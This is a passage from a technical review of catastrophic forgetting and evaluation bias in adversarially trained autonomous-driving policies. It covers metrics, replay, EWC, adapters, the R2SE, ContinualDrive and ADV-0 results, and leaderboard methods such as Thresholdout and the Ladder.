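Suppose that training consists of n updates, each on its own set of scenarios. Let R(i, j) be the success rate on scenario set j after update i, with i = 0 for the policy before any update. An invented example with three updates:

| Policy | Cut-ins | Sudden braking | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| After update 1, on cut-ins | 90% | 60% | 55% |
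| After update 2, on sudden braking | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| After update 3, on merges | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Forgetting on set j is the drop from the best result since the policy trained on that set:

$$F_j=\max_{j\le i\le n}R(i,j)-R(n,j)$$

It is 30 points for cut-ins and 5 for sudden braking, or 17.5 on average. A related measure, backward transfer, compares the final result with the one immediately after training on each set:

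$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left[R(n,j)-R(j,j)\right]$$

Here it is −17.5 points. A positive value would mean that later training had improved the earlier skills.

Neither measure compares the final policy with the original one, whose success rates are in the row for i = 0. Compared with that row, the success rate on cut-ins has fallen by 10 points, although the average over all three sets has risen from 65% to 77%. Someone deciding whether to release the new version needs both facts.

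An average success rate can also hide losses within a single set of scenarios. Suppose a policy solves 800 of 1,000 scenarios, and an update fixes 150 of the 200 failures but breaks 40 of the old successes. The success rate rises from 80% to 91%. But if the situations in the 40 broken scenarios arise on the road more than 3.75 times as often as those in the 150 repaired ones, the new policy fails more often than the old one. This could easily happen in an adversarial loop, because the generator searches for unusual traffic while the old successes include ordinary driving. Researchers can detect the problem by counting the scenarios that change from pass to fail, provided they also know how common each situation is.

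### Four parking tasks in sequence

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on four parking tasks, one after another. The tasks differ only in the angle of the spaces: perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel. The car practised each task for 500,000 steps, and the researchers tested it on all four throughout. They compared PPO and SAC with Drama, which learns a world model and trains a PPO policy inside it.

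PPO and Drama lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after training switched to the first diagonal task. SAC kept it for longer. Its buffer held one million steps, so it retained all the experience of perpendicular parking until the end of the second task. SAC's performance began to fall at around 1.25 million steps, when half of that experience had gone, and by 1.5 million steps none was left.

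Drama's world model gave no advantage. A model of how the car moves may apply to every task, but the policy trained inside it is specific to the current task, and new training overwrites that policy.

When the program picked one of the four tasks at random for each attempt, all three algorithms learned every task about as well as in separate training, so the losses did not come from a lack of capacity. An adversarial loop cannot fully copy this remedy because nobody knows in advance which attacks the generator will find.

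When the order was reversed, agents that began with parallel parking did worse on the other tasks than agents that began with perpendicular parking. In the 2025 study, which used only PPO, agents trained in this order succeeded at none of the tasks. Nolle and colleagues also found that different weights mattered for each task when agents were trained on the tasks separately, but agents trained on them in sequence kept relying on the weights that had mattered for the first task.

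This resembles loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things after long training. Another possible explanation is a badly designed first task, whose reward penalised a car that parked parallel but faced the wrong way. The agents therefore learned from a misleading signal before they reached the easier tasks. Neither study tested whether the ability to learn declines with training time in general, which is the greater concern for a loop that runs for many rounds.

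### Forgetting or overfitting in MindDrive

MindDrive is a driving model built on a language model. One part of it chooses a manoeuvre in words, such as "slow down" or "change lane left", and another turns the choice into a path. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindDrive*, first trained it by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in CARLA, a driving simulator. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a serious error such as a collision or running a red light. They tested the model after each pass through the reinforcement learning stage, on a benchmark of 220 short routes:

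| Passes | Success rate | Overtaking | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (imitation only) | 49.30% | 66.67% | 60.00% |
| 1 | 48.61% | 64.44% | 60.00% |
| 2 | 55.09% | 75.56% | 68.33% |
| 3 | 53.24% | 64.44% | 66.67% |
| 4 | 46.30% | 53.33% | 61.67% |
| 5 | 45.12% | 48.89% | 61.07% |

After five passes, the model did worse than before reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which the policy overfits to recent experience and loses the broader understanding it gained from imitation. The loss of overtaking skill fits this account, since the model could overtake at the start.

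Overfitting alone might produce the same results as those in the table. The reinforcement learning stage used only 44 routes, and a policy fitted to the details of those routes will do worse elsewhere even if it keeps practising every skill. Forgetting through lack of practice does not explain well why overtaking declined most, since overtaking made up 22.7% of the training routes but only 15.8% of the benchmark.

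Separate results at each stage for the 44 training routes and the other routes would help distinguish the explanations. If the model is overfitting, its success rate should keep rising on the training routes while falling on the others. Fu and colleagues report this split only for the standard model, which had two passes. Its success rate rose from 29.55% to 38.64% on the training routes and from 54.71% to 59.41% on the others, so the training still generalised at that stage. The training routes seem to be part of the benchmark, because the two groups' success rates combine to roughly the overall rate.

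Training penalised the model for moving away from the imitation policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their choices of manoeuvre. The two-pass model succeeded on 55.09% of routes with the penalty and 46.73% without it, which is less than imitation alone. The penalty clearly helps, but it would limit overfitting as well as forgetting, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. The difference matters in practice because the natural remedy would be more varied routes for overfitting and practice on old material for forgetting.

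### Replaying old scenarios

The most direct protection is to keep old scenarios in the training mix. If they make up a share ρ of each batch, the change in the old return becomes approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{old}}\;\approx\;\eta\left[\rho\,\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2+(1-\rho)\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}\right]$$

The first term is never negative, so it counteracts the harm from the second. It also grows as an old skill gets worse, because g_old is zero at the peak and increases as the policy moves away from it.

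A program can store either experience or scenarios. SAC's buffer stores experience, meaning the states, actions and rewards of past drives. Nolle and colleagues point out that stored experience is poorly suited to on-policy algorithms such as PPO, because the actions came from outdated policies. Storing scenarios avoids this problem because the current policy can drive through them again and produce new experience.

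For the path generators, training time is a tighter limit than storage. An attack by one car consists of 80 positions, or 160 numbers, so a million attacks on stored scenes would take up less than a gigabyte. But if a fifth of all drives goes to a library of 5,000 old attacks, each attack comes up only about once in 25,000 drives, and a policy might forget a skill in the meantime. AlignADV keeps its library from growing by deleting the oldest variants, while CLIC's random draws keep some easier scenes among the hard ones.

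Retrieval is meant to use this limited time better by selecting which old material to bring back. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) proposes retrieving past failures during lifelong policy learning. The R2SE method retrieves the full recording around each difficult moment and adds randomly chosen ordinary recordings, so that the policy practises the hard case alongside normal driving. Retrieving only failures would leave the 40 cases in the earlier example that the policy handled before the update unprotected until a test showed that it now failed them.

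### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old skills without replaying old scenarios. After each task, it estimates how much each weight matters to the policy's behaviour and makes later changes to the important ones expensive. The loss for task T is

$$L(\theta)=L_T(\theta)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i^{t}\left(\theta_i-\theta_{t,i}^{*}\right)^2$$

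where θ*_{t,i} is the value of weight i at the end of earlier task t, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The importance F_i^t comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. Suppose λ = 1 and two weights each move by 0.2. If their importances are 10 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.002, so training will mostly change the second weight.

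The squared distance matches how a mastered skill deteriorates as the weights move away from the values at which it was best. But the formula treats each weight separately, although weights act together, and it relies on an estimate made at the end of the old task. It also requires a boundary between tasks, which an adversarial loop doesn't have unless the developer chooses one.

In the parking experiments, EWC helped PPO only a little. On a scale where −1 is a complete loss, backward transfer was −0.904 without EWC and −0.764 with its best settings. Making the penalty ten times as strong did not reduce forgetting and slightly weakened the transfer of skills to new tasks. One possible reason is the overlap in important weights that the 2025 study found. If the old and new tasks depend on the same weights, EWC can protect the old skill only by making the new one harder to learn.

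### Adapters and experts

An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay frozen. A common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a layer's weight matrix W with

$$W'=W+\tfrac{1}{r}AB$$

where A has r columns and B has r rows. For a layer with 256 inputs and outputs, W contains 65,536 numbers. With r = 16, A and B together contain 8,192, and training changes only those. Removing the adapter restores the original network exactly.

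However, while the adapter is active, it affects every scene, including those the original policy handled well. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images and which some developers now adapt for driving. They measured how many noteworthy objects each model could identify in 1,000 images of rare road scenes, before and after training on driving data. Published driving models retained 30% to 74% of this ability. One overlooked kerbs and rocks that its original version had recognised.

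For one base model, Mao and colleagues compared several training methods directly:

| Training method | Ability retained | Score on traffic questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 28.7 |
| All weights | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 79.0% | 41.0 |

With LoRA, the model forgot as much as with full training and learned less. Mao and colleagues' method, which chooses among several adapters according to the scene and adds learned prompts matched to the question, retained more but still lost a fifth of the original ability. Another language model scored the answers, and the test did not involve any driving, so the results show a loss of recognition but not how many crashes it would cause.

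MindDrive uses one adapter to choose manoeuvres and another to draw paths, and reinforcement learning updates only the first. When Fu and colleagues used a single adapter for both, the paths got worse, because training on the manoeuvre reward also changed the weights that drew the path.

### How R2SE switches between policies

*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines adapters with a rule for switching them off. The method, R2SE, starts with a general policy trained by imitation. It ranks the training scenes by difficulty, using the quality of the planned path, perception errors and the policy's uncertainty, and selects the hardest 1%. Six adapters then train on these scenes by reinforcement learning while the general policy stays frozen. During driving, R2SE judges from how much the adapters disagree whether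 a scene belongs with the hard cases, and uses the general policy without the adapters if it doesn't.

Liu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on NAVSIM. This benchmark simulates each four-second plan among recorded vehicles that do not react, and its score combines safety, progress and comfort on a scale up to 100:

| Version | Overall score | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | 87.0 | 81.8 |
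| Adapters trained by reinforcement learning only | 87.9 | 80.9 |
| Adapters trained by reinforcement learning and imitation | 89.7 | 84.3 |
| The same with switching (complete R2SE) | 91.6 | 86.8 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the policy safer but slower. Continuing to imitate human drivers restored the lost progress, and switching added almost two more points overall.

Starting from the same policy, R2SE reduced forgetting by 41% and improved the handling of hard cases by 48.7% relative to reinforcement learning that updated all the planning module's weights. Forgetting here means the share of test scenes in which the policy scores lower after the update than before it. Full reinforcement learning matched R2SE's collision-avoidance score of 0.99 but produced overly cautious driving, with progress scores of 0.809 and 0.822 compared with R2SE's 0.868.

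EWC raised the overall score to 88.6 and protected general driving fairly well, but it left the largest share of hard cases unsolved (0.396) and took about four times as much computation. Dynamic Network, which adds separate weights for new cases, improved the hard cases most. It reduced forgetting by 31.1%, less than R2SE did, and scored 2.5 points lower overall.

The two headline percentages agree with the paper's conclusion that R2SE had the least forgetting and the fewest remaining hard cases. But the paper also reports that EWC handled hard cases 19.5% better than R2SE, which is hard to reconcile with EWC having the most hard cases left. The ranking of the overall scores is therefore more reliable than the exact differences in forgetting.

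Liu and colleagues also split the training data into five random parts and added them one at a time. R2SE improved at each step. The parts all contain the same mixture of traffic, so this experiment provides little evidence about forgetting under drift.

### ContinualDrive: testing updates to a deployed planner

*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an updated policy is better than the one already in service, whereas most studies of forgetting test whether a policy retains what it learned during a sequence of updates. Its benchmark, ContinualDrive, updates a trained planner (a driving policy that outputs a path) on one type of traffic after another.

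Li and colleagues divided 413,939 training samples from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving, into seven groups with labels such as following another car, waiting for pedestrians, or standing still. The planner learns to imitate the human drivers in one group before moving to the next. An eighth group, high-speed driving, is left out of the updates and used only to test whether they damage other skills. The labels are loose, since in five groups fewer than 5% of the training samples are of the type the group is named for.

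Two planners went through this process. PlanTF began with moderate skill, passing 32 of the 56 closed-loop test scenarios from the seven groups, and so had room to improve. Diffusion Planner passed 48. Li and colleagues updated each in four ways:

- Full training changes all the weights.
- Adapter training changes only small added modules, which amount to 1.62% of PlanTF's weights and 0.61% of Diffusion Planner's.
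- Adapter training with replay also uses 512 stored samples from each completed group.
- Adapter training with projection removes the part of each gradient that would change the adapter's response to earlier inputs.

Projection can be written as

$$g'=(I-UU^{\top})\,g$$

where g is the gradient for an adapter layer and the columns of U are the main directions of that layer's earlier inputs. A weight change with no component along an earlier input leaves the layer's output for it unchanged. In practice the protection was incomplete. U could hold only 16 directions per layer, and in one run the optimiser, which rescales the gradient after projection, let about 10% of the update leak into the protected directions.

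Each combination ran twice in the original order, with different random seeds, and once in reverse, which gave 24 runs. The closed-loop tests lasted 20 seconds each, with the other vehicles either repeating their recorded movements or following the Intelligent Driver Model. Under log replay, the average driving scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Update method | PlanTF, original order | PlanTF, reverse order | Diffusion Planner, original order | Diffusion Planner, reverse order |
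|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Full training | 0.258 | 0.364 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.454 | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.828 | 0.786 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 0.510 | 0.832 | 0.821 |

The columns for the original order show the first of the two seeds. No method measurably improved on the original planner in any of the 24 runs, but the test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17, so it could have missed smaller gains. Li and colleagues therefore tested the eight final planners from the first seed on 630 scenarios from the same groups. All eight scored below the original. Diffusion Planner scored 0.851 before the updates, 0.820 after updates with replay, and 0.829 after updates with projection.

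Training on the groups in sequence caused much of the damage. PlanTF, with all its weights free to change, scored 0.480 when trained on all seven groups together and 0.258 when trained on them in sequence. Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822 with joint training and 0.318 with sequential training. But even joint training did not beat the original planners, so preventing forgetting would not have been enough to make these updates worthwhile.

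### Four choices that change the verdict

ContinualDrive also tests how much the conclusion depends on the measurement method. Li and colleagues vary four "axes": the type of test, the reference policy, the point in training at which they compare results, and the order or random seed of the updates.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests could give opposite results. PlanTF improved in 6 of its 12 runs on the open-loop test, which measures the distance between the planned path and the human's, but it drove worse in closed-loop simulation in all 12. With replay, its planned paths moved 1.5 metres closer to the human's on average, while its driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. A developer who approved updates based on open-loop error would have released planners that drove worse.

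The reference policy matters because of the row for i = 0. For seven groups, the average change from the original planner splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{final}}=\Delta_{\text{learned}}+\tfrac{6}{7}\,\text{BWT}$$

Δ_learned is the average difference between the score on a group immediately after training on it and the original score. Over PlanTF's 12 runs, Δ_learned was −0.130, so the planner had already become worse at each type of traffic by the time it finished training on it. Backward transfer leaves out this loss, so its value of −0.007 suggests almost no forgetting even though the total change was −0.135.

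In the comparisons behind that backward transfer, PlanTF failed 116 scenarios it had passed just after training on their group, and passed 117 it had failed at that point. These changes nearly cancel, so the backward transfer figures don't reflect them. Some of the changes are due to chance, because two runs of the same method with different seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. The number of newly failed scenarios is therefore meaningful only when compared with the variation between seeds.

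Comparing policies only at the end of training can hide a temporary collapse or exaggerate a late one. Diffusion Planner with plain adapters drove about as well as with replay until the last scenario group, "standing still", when its score dropped by 0.468. In reverse order, this group came first, and later updates recovered most of the loss. When Li and colleagues moved the group to the middle, the score collapsed there and the next update largely restored it. After the final update, replay was ahead of plain adapters by 0.510 in the original order but by only 0.011 in reverse.

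Replay and projection prevented almost all of the damage when the harmful group came last. Neither could help when it came first, because both begin protecting skills only from the second group. Training Diffusion Planner with adapters on this group caused 1.75 to 2.02 times as much collateral damage as full training did, which is further evidence that a small adapter does not by itself protect earlier skills. Li and colleagues did not average the weights over time, a common way to stabilise such planners, so the collapse may be partly due to their training recipe.

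Replay protected the groups it stored better than it protected other driving. For Diffusion Planner, replay limited forgetting on the trained groups to 0.32 metres of path error, compared with 8.76 metres for adapters alone. In high-speed driving, which was never replayed, the error rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of this rise appeared after the first update, before replay had begun, and part of the rise may come from the change to unaveraged weights.

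Li and colleagues recommend judging each update by comparing its closed-loop driving with that of the deployed policy, and using open-loop error only as a warning of collapse. They also recommend counting the scenarios that go from success to failure after an update, reporting the worst stage as well as the final one, trying several training orders, and holding some scenarios out of training entirely.

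### Forgetting in adversarial loops

The parking studies, MindDrive, R2SE, ContinualDrive and the tests of vision-language models used fixed tasks, scripted hazards, recordings, or hard cases that the policy met in ordinary training, rather than traffic generated to defeat the policy. They show that driving policies forget and that replay can help, but not how quickly a policy forgets when a generator keeps changing its attacks.

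CLIC measured forgetting directly on adversarial scenarios. For every 1,000 scenarios in its library, training fixed about 237 failures but caused about 60 new ones in scenarios the policy had previously passed. The policy started untrained, so some of those earlier passes were probably luck rather than skill. The Stackelberg Driver Model gives clearer evidence of harm, because its policy had already learned to drive in ordinary traffic and crashed more often there after the adversarial stage.

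An adversarial loop could make the order effect in ContinualDrive worse. The training order depends on how the generator responds to the policy, and a typical run ends with the hardest attacks, so no later training repairs the damage. The schedule that Ye and colleagues found ends with calm traffic, but they did not test whether this prevents forgetting. Cycling between attacks might even help, if the generator returns to an old attack before the policy has completely lost its defence against it.

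Measuring the loss would take little computation. A researcher could save the policy and the attacks on 400 scenes at ten points during training, then run every saved policy against every saved set of attacks. That makes 40,000 nine-second drives, which would take a little over three hours on one computer at ten steps per simulated second and MetaDrive's top speed of 300 steps per second. Adding a fixed set of unaltered recordings would show whether ordinary driving had also become worse.

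## Measuring progress when the tests change with the policy

A crash rate depends on the traffic as well as the policy, and an adversarial loop changes both. Researchers test these policies in four kinds of traffic, and each has a bias that can make a policy look better or worse than it is.

### Four kinds of test traffic

| Test traffic | Advantage | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks generated against each policy | Targets the policy's current weaknesses | Policies face different traffic, and a weak generator makes any policy look safe |
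| A fixed library of old attacks | All policies face the same traffic | The attacks targeted other policies, and developers can tune a policy to the library |
| Attacks from a generator not used in training | Exposes defences that work only against the training generator | Generators often share a traffic model and its blind spots |
| Unaltered recordings | The traffic really occurred | Few scenes are dangerous, and replayed cars do not react |

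Newly generated attacks depend on how the policy drove beforehand. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares generators by having the policy drive each recorded scene twice. The generator plans an attack based on the first drive, and the attacking car follows that plan exactly during the second. A policy that slows down early the second time escapes an attack timed for the first drive. That may be good defensive driving, but a policy that drives a little differently each time could also escape.

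With a fixed library, all policies face the same attacks, but an attack works best against the policy it targeted. A newer policy may reach the danger point half a second earlier or later, so the attacking car misses it even if the policy has not learned to avoid attacks. Even an untrained policy got through most of the attacks in CLIC's library.

Testing a policy on attacks from an unfamiliar generator shows whether its defence carries over. However, CAT, ADV-0, SEAL and SAGE all take their candidate paths from versions of the same predictor and alter one car at a time, so testing against all four only covers four ways of choosing among similar paths.

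Testing on unaltered recordings avoids the generator's influence. But a set of 100 scenes typically produces only 15 to 20 crashes, and some of those crashes may be rear-end collisions caused only by log replay.

### Separating the policy from the generator

Let C(i, j) be the crash rate of policy version i against generator version j. A researcher who tests each policy only against its current generator sees the change from C(1, 1) to C(2, 2), which has two parts:

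$$C(2,2)-C(1,1)=\big[C(2,1)-C(1,1)\big]+\big[C(2,2)-C(2,1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the policy, and the second is the effect of changing the generator. In an invented example, the crash rates are:

| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 30% | 45% |
| New policy | 15% | 30% |

The researcher sees the crash rate stay at 30%, although the new policy crashes half as often as the old one against the old generator and a third less often against the new one. If instead the policy had not changed and the new generator had been weaker, the crash rate would have fallen without any progress.

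The Stackelberg Driver Model gives a real example of a weak generator. When the policy and the traffic were trained in turns, the policy rarely crashed in the learned traffic because the background cars usually hit each other first.

ADV-0's results show how much the choice of test generator can affect measured progress. Policies trained with its evolving generator earned 3.57 points more reward than those trained with its fixed generator when both groups were tested against the fixed generator, and 4.46 more when both were tested against the evolving one. If each group had been tested only against the generator it trained with, the measured gain would have been 2.44 points, which is between about a third and almost half smaller. The measured drop in the penalty for safety violations would also have been smaller, at 6% instead of 9% or 10%.

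A generator that adapts only once can make training worse. With TD3, one of the study's six learning algorithms, the researchers retrained a generator against the initial policy and then froze it. Policies trained on its attacks crashed in 37.8% of test drives, compared with 34.4% for policies trained only on recordings and 25.5% for policies whose generator kept adapting.

These comparisons use finished policies, so they do not show progress within a run. Niu and colleagues measured that progress for CLIC by saving the policy and the difficulty predictor after each of the ten rounds, then testing every policy on scenarios selected by every predictor. Later policies succeeded more often on any one predictor's selection, which shows that the policy was improving. The curriculum was also becoming harder, since any one policy tended to succeed less often on later selections. The first-round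 policy was an exception. It did better on some later selections, apparently because it was still too weak for the difficulty ratings to mean much.

### CLIC's test on its own library

CLIC's success rate rose from 62.0% to 79.8% in a test on its whole scenario library, which also supplied the training scenarios. Memorisation explains little of the rise, because the policy trained on at most 1,280 scenarios, or 2% of the library. Even if the policy had failed all of them at first and passed all of them later, they would have added only 2 points, so most of the rise must have come from scenarios it had not trained on.

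But the other 98% closely resemble the training scenarios. They come from the same generator and use the same straight road, and the background cars repeat their stored movements whatever the policy does. Niu and colleagues also compared several settings for the learning algorithm on the full library, which left no unused scenarios for a final test.

The result shows that the policy mastered this library, but not how it would handle a bend, a junction or another generator's attacks. Holding back part of the library would help only a little, because the held-out attacks would come from the same source. Even after training, the policy crashed about once every 200 metres, but that absolute rate has no meaning outside the library.

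### ADV-0's test across generators

ADV-0's researchers trained policies in five ways and tested each in five kinds of traffic. They repeated every combination with six learning algorithms and five random seeds, which makes 150 trained policies. All of them trained on 400 Waymo scenes and drove through 100 others, with new attacks for each policy. The average crash rates were:

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's attacks | CAT's attacks | SAGE's attacks | Rule's attacks | Average |
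|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, evolving generator | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| Hand-written rule | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Recordings only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |

ADV-0 with an evolving generator had the lowest crash rate in every column. Its policies also covered 71.0% of their route, compared with 67.6% for CAT and 64.4% for training on recordings.

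The table does not support the paper's claim that the other methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones. Under the rule's attacks, policies trained with CAT crashed less often (26.1%) than policies trained on those attacks (27.9%). Under CAT's attacks, policies trained with the rule crashed only slightly less often than policies trained with CAT. The two methods' crash rates against their own attacks add up to 59.2 points, compared with 57.2 against each other's. If each method had an advantage against its own attacks, the first sum would be smaller. In the earlier tests of SAGE, both CAT and the rule did have this advantage, so the effect may depend on the experimental set-up.

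The rule's collision rate also differs puzzlingly between two experiments. In the researchers' separate comparison of generators, the rule caused a collision in 70% of scenes against a policy trained on recordings with the PPO algorithm. In the cross-test, PPO policies trained on recordings crashed in only 38% of the scenes attacked by the rule. The other generators had nearly the same rates in both experiments (37% and 38% for CAT, 41% and 42% for ADV-0). The cross-test may have used a milder version of the rule, which would make the rule's column a poor guide to how the policies handle extreme attacks.

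No policy was trained on SAGE's attacks, so the SAGE column gives the fairest comparison between the adversarial methods. ADV-0 with an evolving generator beat CAT by 4.4 points in that column, but it beat the version with a fixed generator by only 0.7.

ADV-0's advantage over CAT is more consistent across learning algorithms than the benefit of retraining its generator. With an evolving generator, ADV-0 beat CAT with all six algorithms, by between 2.6 and 5.5 points on average across the five kinds of traffic. It beat the fixed generator by 5.9 points with TD3 but by only 0.2 to 1.8 points with the other five algorithms, so TD3 accounts for more than half of the average benefit of retraining.

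The same researchers used ADV-0 to fine-tune two planners trained by imitation: PlanTF and SMART, which builds its path step by step, as a language model builds a sentence. PlanTF's crash rate fell by 12.7 points against ADV-0's attacks, by 10.2 against SAGE's and by 2.1 in recorded traffic. SMART's fell by 12.0, 9.6 and 2.5. The measured improvement was about five or six times as large against the generator used in training as in recorded traffic.

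### How reusing test scenes flatters a policy

Thirty training runs per method average out much of the chance in training, but all of them use the same 100 test scenes. If a policy would crash in 15% of all scenes of this kind, its measured crash rate on 100 random ones has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15\times0.85}{100}}\approx0.036$$

or 3.6 points. Now suppose a developer tests 50 equally good variants and reports the best. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the 50 rates will be about 2.25 standard errors below the true one. The winner will seem to crash in about 7% of scenes, an apparent improvement of 8 points with no real one.

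In practice the errors are not independent, because all the variants face the same scenes. Suppose every variant crashes in the same 10 scenes and passes the same 80, and has an even chance of crashing in each of the remaining 10. The average crash rate is still 15%, but the best of 50 variants now looks only about 3.4 points better than the rest. Sharing scenes doesn't make the absolute crash rate more accurate, though. If the 100 scenes are easier than most, every variant will look safer than it is.

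Reuse is more harmful when each result influences the next attempt. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe how this can overfit a model to test data on which it never trained. A developer who keeps every change that lowers the crash rate on the test scenes gradually selects a policy that suits those scenes. For k variants chosen in advance and n scenes, a standard bound limits the chance that any of the measured rates is wrong by more than ε:

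$$\Pr(\text{any error}>\varepsilon)\;\le\;2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 50 variants and 100 scenes, the developer can be 95% confident only that every measured rate is within 20 percentage points of the true rate. With 10,000 scenes, the margin is 2 points. Neither margin is guaranteed once the developer uses earlier results to choose later variants.

ADV-0 reports test results for the version of each policy that did best in validation during training. It splits its 500 selected scenes into 400 for training and 100 for testing, which leaves no obvious third set for validation. If validation used the test scenes, all the crash rates in the table are somewhat too low. The comparison between methods should be less affected, because every method's policy was selected the same way.

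The researchers may also have compared ADV-0's settings on the test scenes, since they report the same 24.0% for the chosen settings as for the cross-test. Other values for two of the generator's retraining settings gave 24.4% to 25.5%, so choosing the best values could explain only part of ADV-0's 3.9-point lead over CAT.

### Anchor sets and hidden scenes

An anchor set is a set of test scenarios that stays the same throughout a project. For an adversarial loop, it could contain unaltered recordings and attacks saved from several generators at several stages of training. Running each new policy on it shows whether the policy has improved against fixed traffic. The developer can also run each new generator against a few saved older policies to see whether the attacks have become weaker.

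However, anchor sets become less useful over time. Their attacks target older policies, so newer ones may avoid them by driving differently, and repeated use can lead to the overfitting described above. Adding new scenarios keeps the test difficult, but the results can't be compared with earlier ones unless the developer also runs the old policies on the new scenarios.

Hidden scenes make overfitting harder because developers cannot examine or train on them. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from the research lab KE:SAI, announces the AlpaSim challenge, a driving competition the lab organises with NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab. Teams submit a complete policy, and the organisers run it in closed-loop simulation on thousands of hidden scenes from ten countries. Every team gets the same fixed number of official submissions, and smaller public sets of scenes are available for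 development.

A test of this size measures crash rates much more precisely. With 5,000 scenes and a crash rate of 15%, the standard error is half a percentage point instead of 3.6. But the organisers have to provide a lot of computation for photorealistic closed-loop simulation, and developers cannot study the scenes in which their policy failed. The organisers of an adversarial version would also have to keep the generator secret, since anyone who had it could train against it.

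### Limiting what each test reveals

Each score on the hidden scenes still reveals something about them. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits this information. For driving, it would compare a policy's crash rate on the training scenes with its rate on the hidden ones. If the two rates are close, the developer learns only that. If they differ, the developer receives the hidden-scene rate with random noise added. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden scenes, but only while the number of disagreements stays within a limit, which grows at most with the square of the number of scenes.

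The guarantee assumes that both sets of scenes are random samples from the same source. In an adversarial loop, the policy trains on generated attacks, so its crash rate in training could differ from its crash rate on the hidden scenes simply because the traffic differs. The developer would have to compare similar traffic, such as unaltered training scenes with unaltered hidden scenes.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a simpler rule for competitions. The organiser releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The organiser also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. If the margin is 2 points and the best crash rate so far is 14%, the organiser reports 14% for a policy that scores 13%, and 10% for one that scores 10.3%. Starting from 14%, the organiser can release at most seven lower scores, however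 many policies the team submits, so the team learns little about the individual scenes.

The worst-case error of the Ladder is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for k submissions and n test examples. It grows very slowly with the number of submissions, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k. But the test set has to be large. Leaving out the constant factor, 50 submissions give an error of 34 points with 100 scenes, and bringing it down to 5 points takes about 31,000. If participants open several accounts, the required number of examples grows in proportion to the number of accounts, as *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows.

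The Ladder also hides improvements smaller than its margin. With a 2-point margin, a developer would not have seen the average gain of 1.8 points from ADV-0's evolving generator. Its protection against overfitting is not always necessary, either. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking barely changed, because participants had overfitted very little.

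Both methods protect against overfitting to particular scenes. But if all the hidden scenes contain attacks from one generator, the measured crash rate is valid only for that generator's traffic.

### One set of weights on several benchmarks

Testing a policy on several benchmarks makes it harder for the policy to succeed by fitting just one. The weights must stay the same throughout, because retuning them for each benchmark produces several specialized policies. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that earlier fully open driving models either used a single benchmark or had separately tuned weights for each. KE:SAI's policy, released in November 2026 in the software package py123d_garage, uses one set of weights on six benchmarks. Without tuning for individual benchmarks, it performs about as well on each as the best published policies trained by imitation alone.

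KE:SAI also published a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures. Readers can see from such a log how many variants the developers tried before choosing one. They need this number to judge how much the selection may have inflated the result.

Using one policy on every benchmark also has drawbacks. The policy can rely only on sensors that all the benchmarks provide, so KE:SAI left out laser scanning. The benchmarks may also overlap with the training data, which for KE:SAI included AlpaSim's public training scenes. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues) avoids this overlap by training entirely on synthetic traffic, in which the learning policies drive among each other on maps from the CARLA simulator. Without further training, its policies came close to the best published results on several planning benchmarks.

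Conclusions about adversarial training can depend on the dataset. Ye and colleagues compared collisions under their schedule and under CAT, and reached different conclusions on Waymo and nuScenes scenes.

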